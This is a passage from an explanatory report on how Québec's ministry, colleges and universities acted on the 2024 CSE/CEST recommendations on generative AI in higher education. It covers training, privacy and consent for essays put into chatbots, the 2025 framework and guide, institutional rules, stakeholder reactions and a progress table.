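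Teachers need training too, and many said during the consultation that they had no time for it. College and university teachers are specialists in their subjects, and not all have studied teaching, let alone teaching with technology. Much of the training available was in short, one-off sessions. A university representative said that the people responsible for training teachers knew no more about AI than the teachers did.

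Most of the remaining recommendations on digital competency are about resources. The ministry would fund local training and course materials (Recommendation 13), help institutions maintain their equipment (15), and make planning for digital change a regular part of their funding (11). Institutions would include more training time in teachers' workloads and hire support staff (14). But a cégep probably couldn't change workloads much by itself, because the state has a role in collective agreements. Like the recommendations on assessment, these don't specify amounts.

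### Counselling, energy and copyright

The CSE and the CEST say several other ethical issues are beyond their mandate, but include them because these issues might lead a teacher to reject a tool that works well in class.

Several cégeps were using Ali, a chatbot that directs students to psychosocial services. Unions and other organizations feared that it would gradually replace the professionals it was supposed to refer students to, and that students in serious difficulty would be neglected. Vulnerable students might also confide in general-purpose chatbots that weren't designed for mental health care. The report lists the replacement of professional services among the reasons for its final recommendations, but none of them addresses it.

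The CSE and the CEST cite a 2023 study in which 1,000 text requests used as much electricity as 16% of a smartphone charge, while 1,000 images used about 950 full charges. At those rates, a class of 40 could send 25 text prompts each for about a sixth of one charge, but generating one image each would use 38 charges. The figures exclude training and equipment manufacturing, and larger models may use far more. Still, a teacher concerned about energy should probably consider images first. The two bodies want institutions to respect the choice of people who avoid AI for environmental reasons.

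Companies may have trained their models on copyrighted works without permission, and it was unclear who owned the output. Teachers also worried about losing control of course materials that someone uploads. Artists' demands have continued since the report. In June 2025, six cultural unions launched a manifesto, *L'art est humain*, asking governments to act quickly to defend human creators, according to Obvia (2026), a Québec observatory on the social effects of AI.

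### Putting a student's essay into a chatbot

Under Recommendation 20, a teacher who wants to use a chatbot for a first round of feedback on a class's essays must first explain the risks to personal information and copyright. The chatbot's provider may keep the essays and use them to train its models, and models have occasionally reproduced personal information from their training data. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT apparently let some users see other people's conversation histories. Removing names helps, but an essay about a student's illness or immigration case may still identify its author.

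The teacher then needs each student's consent, and must describe the alternative before asking. If refusing is reasonable given the course's objectives, the student gets an equivalent activity with the same objectives and marking criteria, and similar time and effort. In this case, the teacher could comment on the essay personally. In a course on evaluating AI feedback, where refusing might defeat the purpose, the student could submit a sample text instead of their own.

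The recommendation also requires the alternative to take the *teacher* no more time and effort. This is difficult if the teacher is using the chatbot to save time, because commenting by hand will nearly always take longer. A teacher with many refusals would have a reason to discourage them, and students may already hesitate to refuse someone who grades them. Boivin and colleagues go further, arguing that students should be free not to use AI in a course, particularly if they would have to create an account or submit their work. They also note that free tools usually protect privacy less well than paid ones, which leaves poorer students less protected.

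The CSE and the CEST quote Québec's privacy law for private companies, but public colleges and universities come under a separate act on access to documents and personal information. Since September 2023, that act has required public bodies to assess the privacy risks before they send personal information outside Québec. If the essays contain personal information and the chatbot's servers are outside Québec, a signed consent form is probably not enough, and the teacher should ask the institution first.

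Under Recommendation 18, the ministry would support continuing education on privacy and cybersecurity for teachers and students. But the CSE and the CEST recognize that individuals can't be expected to master every privacy policy, and they want public authorities to regulate acceptable uses. Recommendation 19 would do more to solve the teacher's problem. The government would work with Québec's AI sector on responsible tools that are, in the English summary's words, "local and designed for the reality of higher education in Québec". A shared tool could keep essays in the province and give every student the same access, though the teacher would still have to ask before uploading them.

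## What the ministry, colleges and universities did with the report

Thirteen of the 20 recommendations are for action by the ministry or the government. Most of the other seven concern decisions within a course, but under Recommendation 4, institutions and researchers would share their expertise and guidelines and maintain permanent, coordinated monitoring of AI, so that each college doesn't have to work everything out alone.

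The central proposal, Recommendation 2, is for the ministry to create a national consultation body that includes every group in higher education. Its members would agree on a common vision, basic principles and priorities, and under Recommendation 6 they would write guidelines on assessment.

This approach was a compromise between contributors who wanted direction from the ministry and those who wanted it to limit its involvement. The ministry would bring together the people affected by the guidelines to help write them, and institutions and teachers would still make their own decisions. The drawback is that groups with different interests find it easiest to agree on general statements, and institutions can ignore guidelines they dislike.

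### The national consultation body

Pascale Déry, then the minister, announced the body on 13 August 2024, less than four months after the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation (CSE) and the CEST presented their report. CSE president Monique Brodeur writes in the council's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025) that the decision follows directly from the report, and the government gave the same explanation in a CNW release. Brodeur also presented the report at UNESCO, which later asked the council to help with its AI competency framework for students.

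The body first met on 8 October 2024 and finished its work in March 2025. Its main product is a framework, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Déploiement et intégration de l'intelligence artificielle en enseignement supérieur* (2025), which lists 34 members. Fourteen represented institutions, six came from the ministry, and four came from student federations. Six came from unions and staff federations, but only three of them represented teachers or professors. The other four came from AI research organizations and the ministry of cybersecurity and digital technology. The list includes no First Nations or Inuit organization, although the First Nations college Kiuna had sent a brief in 2023.

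The members and the ministry proposed ten visions, which the group narrowed to two and then merged. The group also reduced 68 suggested principles to five. The vision and principles are broad. One principle is that AI should complement people without replacing them, and another is that its use should be transparent and rest on free and informed consent. The group's five orientations are more specific. To draft them, it began by ranking the recommendations of the CSE and the CEST and sorting them into five categories. Four of these have the same names as parts of the 2024 report.

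The mandate bars the body from replacing the institutions' decision-making bodies or interfering with academic freedom. This restriction respects the conditions set by the CSE and the CEST, but the body can do little if two colleges adopt contradictory rules.

### How the ministry's guidance compares with the recommendations

Déry released the framework and a practical guide on 18 August 2025 (QCNA, *Quebec issues AI integration guidelines as experts question future of technology*, 2025). Institutions don't have to adopt either document (Academica, *QC unveils guides for AI use in higher education*).

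IVADO, a Montréal consortium for AI research and training, wrote the ministry's 2025 guide, *Intégration responsable de l'intelligence artificielle dans les établissements d'enseignement supérieur*, with help from the AI institute Mila. The team interviewed about 40 people from May to July 2025. Réjean Roy, IVADO's director of training, sat on the national body, helped write the framework and coordinate the guide, and is listed among the guide's interviewees. The framework and the guide are therefore less independent of each other than they look.

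Together, the framework and the guide cover most of Recommendation 2. The framework provides the common vision and principles. The guide gives institutions a model structure for governing AI, a grid of strategic questions and a self-assessment, which are the kind of decision aids the CSE and the CEST wanted. The ministry expects the framework to change in line with higher education's maturity and strategic issues.

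The ministry followed two parts of the recommendation less closely. The CSE and the CEST wanted it to ensure that commercial interests don't drive the adoption of AI, but none of the framework's five principles covers this. They also wanted a process for verifying that AI is effective and safe. The guide leaves this mainly to each institution, which should check tools before buying them and then track indicators. Its example of an indicator of effectiveness is how much faster admission applications are processed with AI. That may be useful to a registrar, but it doesn't measure learning, which was the CSE and the CEST's main worry.

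Recommendation 6 had a less direct result. The body's published mandate doesn't mention assessment, and a few pages of the guide are the closest thing to the guidelines that the CSE and the CEST requested. The guide matches their advice on course outlines almost exactly. It says that outlines and assignment instructions should systematically state the rules on AI and whether students must declare any use of it. The framework is weaker and only suggests that a teacher could put such rules in the outline.

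The CSE and the CEST had also proposed that their rule on copying AI output in full without acknowledgement should apply by default when teachers give no instructions. Neither the framework nor the guide's advice on course outlines sets a common default. The framework defines honest use as acknowledging AI's contribution to a piece of work, within whatever rules apply. The guide offers examples from several institutions, some much stricter than the CSE and the CEST's rule. Under the framework, everyone, not only students, should verify what AI produces. Its example is an employee who has AI compare suppliers' bids and must check the results before presenting them to management.

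The framework also covers student services, which the 20 recommendations left out. A psychosocial chatbot should direct students to the right services and support front-line staff without replacing them. A college can't treat an AI tutor as a substitute for a help centre.

The framework also includes Recommendation 5, on teachers' right to decide. Under the framework, each person chooses whether to use AI, in light of their expertise, and in teaching that choice should take constructive alignment into account. But the guide encourages departments to help set the rules. It gives the example of a literature department that accepts or encourages a use of AI that the computing department prohibits, because their learning objectives differ. Here a department applies the CSE and the CEST's test instead of a teacher, so an individual teacher who disagrees may have less freedom than Recommendation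 5 implies.

The framework is more favourable to AI than the 2024 report. The CSE and the CEST wrote their recommendations in case generative AI became normal. The body wants to unite higher education around the "democratization" of AI, so that AI isn't reserved for specialists and the well-off. The ministry adds that people may have good reasons not to use AI and that large-scale use should not be the norm. These positions are compatible if democratization means access rather than use, but a college could cite the framework to justify either buying everyone a licence or using AI very sparingly.

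The framework's discussion of energy is less careful. The ministry writes that each request to a tool like ChatGPT can cause major greenhouse gas emissions. This is hard to reconcile with the very low figure the CSE and the CEST cited for text requests.

The CSE and the CEST considered regulation beyond higher education, including audits, essential for dealing with bias and threats to privacy. The main federal attempt, Bill C-27, would have regulated high-impact AI systems, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The framework relies instead on existing Québec law and on provincial strategies for AI and cybersecurity. These can guide how a college handles students' data, but they probably won't help it find out how a company trained its model.

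### Training and shared resources

The body's action plan has five parts and was due to finish by December 2026. Besides publishing the framework and the guide, the ministry was to set up communities of practice, list available training and create a toolbox of AI uses that institutions could share. The plan includes no budget. Elsie Lefebvre became minister in the fall of 2026 and took over the plan near its end.

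The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur (2026) has since published the inventory of training. It also released *Activités de partage et ressources en intelligence artificielle* (2026), which collects the work of three of its partners between August 2025 and June 2026. Much of this work relies on networks that existed before the report, so it is hard to know how much of the training the report caused. REPTIC has connected colleges' advisers on digital teaching since 2004, and the other two partners, Éductive and i-mersion CP, were running by 2020.

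Participation was modest. The ministry gives both registrations and attendance for five sessions, for which 530 people signed up and 300 came, though some may have attended more than one. A group of advisers who met four times to develop a shared teaching resource shrank from 32 people to 11, although participants praised the approach. A round table in May 2026 drew 160 people. These figures exclude anything that other organizations or the institutions themselves offered.

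Many of the sessions were for educational advisers, who then help teachers, which is a reasonable way to reach many teachers cheaply. But in Recommendation 9 the CSE and the CEST also asked the ministry to give teachers time to redesign their assessments, which an hour-long lunchtime session doesn't provide.

The shared resources may be more useful, because teachers can adapt them without attending anything. Unlike the philosophy department that moved its essays into the classroom to keep AI out, two philosophy teachers at the Cégep de Matane designed workshops in which students use generative AI to develop their thinking skills. A teacher at the Cégep de Drummondville used generative AI to build an application that combines lesson planning, comments on assignments, grades and a way to identify students at risk. REPTIC published a guide for college advisers in April 2026 and planned a document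 to help teachers decide whether generative AI belongs in a particular course, the same question the CSE and CEST's test addresses.

### Rules in colleges and universities

Some institutions had rules before the CSE and the CEST made their recommendations. In 2023 the Université de Montréal changed its disciplinary regulations so that using AI-generated content in an assessment without explicit permission counts as plagiarism. The CSE and the CEST quoted that rule in their report. The Cégep du Vieux-Montréal had a charter on AI by May 2023.

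The ministry's guide describes two other colleges' rules. The Cégep Marie-Victorin prohibits generative AI by default in assessments that count towards the grade, unless the course outline or instructions allow it, and treats unauthorized use as fraud. The Cégep de Valleyfield requires students to declare their use of AI, describe the steps they followed and provide their prompts. Both rules resemble parts of the CSE and the CEST's advice, but this doesn't show that either college took its rule from the report.

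These rules can lead to very different results. Suppose a course outline doesn't mention AI, and a student asks ChatGPT for an essay plan, then writes the essay alone. At Marie-Victorin, this would be fraud. At the Université de Montréal, it would probably be plagiarism, since the plan is AI-generated content. Valleyfield's declaration rule would require the student to explain how they got the plan and include the prompt. Under the default that the CSE and the CEST proposed, this would not be a breach, because the student didn't copy out the AI's text in full.

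A default ban is easier to enforce in theory, and it protects a teacher who forgot to mention AI. But it makes minor help from AI an offence that teachers can rarely prove. Valleyfield's rule is more informative, though it takes students more work to follow. Normand Roy, an education professor at the Université de Montréal, warns in the guide that if rules are too complicated, people may stop applying them and give up on transparency. Requiring students to disclose every prompt could have that effect in a course where they use AI constantly for small tasks.

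The Cégep régional de Lanaudière (2026) has a clearer link to the report. Its January 2026 guidelines cite a 2025 ministry document, so the CSE and the CEST's ideas probably reached the cégep through the ministry. The guidelines promote a thoughtful, safe, ethical and ecological use of generative AI, and let each of its three colleges add teaching guidelines. According to a footnote, the cégep prepared the document without generative AI. IVADO's team, by contrast, used ChatGPT and another AI tool to find sources for the ministry's guide and could use Claude to improve the wording.

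Universities have contributed tools as well as rules. The guide includes a Université de Sherbrooke scale that runs from a ban on AI to unrestricted use, and course-outline icons inspired by UQAM's. A common scale would ease one of the problems with leaving every decision to the teacher, because students could learn a few levels instead of a new policy for each course.

Under the guide's suggested timetable, an institution starting from scratch would spend 11 to 19 months consulting people, drafting rules and testing them before the rules applied everywhere. A college that began in September 2025 would finish its pilot between August 2026 and April 2027, and the models that students use would have changed in the meantime. The ministry suggests amending existing policies where possible, which would be faster.

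### Reactions from students, unions and universities

The college students' federation (FECQ), which represents nearly 70,000 students, welcomed the national body. The FECQ (2024) wanted it to help make AI a normal part of higher education and warned colleges against starting a "witch hunt". Its priorities included avoiding systematic bans, training students and reducing differences between institutions' policies. Antoine Dervieux, the federation's president, found it incoherent that one cégep taught the ethical use of ChatGPT while another hardly mentioned it. A year later, another FECQ representative argued in the ministry's guide that a ban would be the real mistake, because graduates would not know how to use AI responsibly when they entered workplaces that use it.

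The FECQ got the body it wanted, but not consistent policies. In February 2026 the FEC-CSQ (2026), a college teachers' union, credited the CSE and the CEST's report with leading to the body and the practical guides, but noted marked differences between institutions. These differences were a predictable result of the compromise, because the body has to respect every institution's autonomy and so can't make their rules match.

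Professors had a different complaint. Madeleine Pastinelli, the president of the FQPPU, held one of the national body's 34 seats, and the FNEEQ, the teachers' federation within the CSN, held another. Yet the FQPPU's brief of April 2026 still described AI as a transformation without collegial governance. Professors evidently didn't think one seat gave them a say in what their own universities were doing.

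University managers quoted in the guide are more positive. Pascale Lefrançois, a vice-rector at the Université de Montréal, says the university was defensive at first but now recognizes AI's significant contributions, provided there are good rules. However, QCNA reports that some experts questioned the technology's direction and long-term effects when the ministry released its documents.

Université Laval's student affairs commission took a cautious position in its *Perspective étudiante sur les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026). The document is advice to the university, not a rule, and draws on 2025 documents from the ministry and the CEST. The commission considers training for students and teachers one of the main ways to improve how people use AI. It also emphasizes the gap between good performance and lasting learning, and students' fear of being wrongly suspected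 as well as of plagiarism itself. Some of the people it consulted said that it is hard to fund independent research and to draw attention to findings of negative effects. If they are right, the public research in Recommendation 1 is still badly needed.

### Progress on the main recommendations to the state

The ministry's published work on AI mainly concerns seven of the 13 recommendations to the state.

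| Recommendation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Lead through a national body and common principles | Partly done | Body created in August 2024 and framework released in August 2025, but no principle on commercial interests and no system-wide check that AI works (ministry's framework) |
| 5. Reaffirm that teachers decide whether to use AI | Done | August 2025 (ministry's framework) |
| 6. Have the body write guidelines on assessment | Partly done | Advice on course outlines and disclosure in August 2025, in a guide that IVADO wrote (ministry's guide) |
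| 7. Support the sharing of practices and check the effect on grades and R scores | Partly done | Shared activities and resources in 2025–2026, but no published measurement of the effect on R scores (ministry's collection) |
| 9. Give teachers and support staff time and training to revise assessments | Partly done | Training in 2025–2026, mostly for advisers (ministry's collection) |
| 12. Update the digital competency framework and affirm its importance | Partly done | Importance affirmed in August 2025, with the 2019 version still as the reference (ministry's framework) |
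| 13. Fund local training and course materials | Partly done | Support for three existing partners and an inventory of training in 2026 (ministry's collection; ministry's inventory) |
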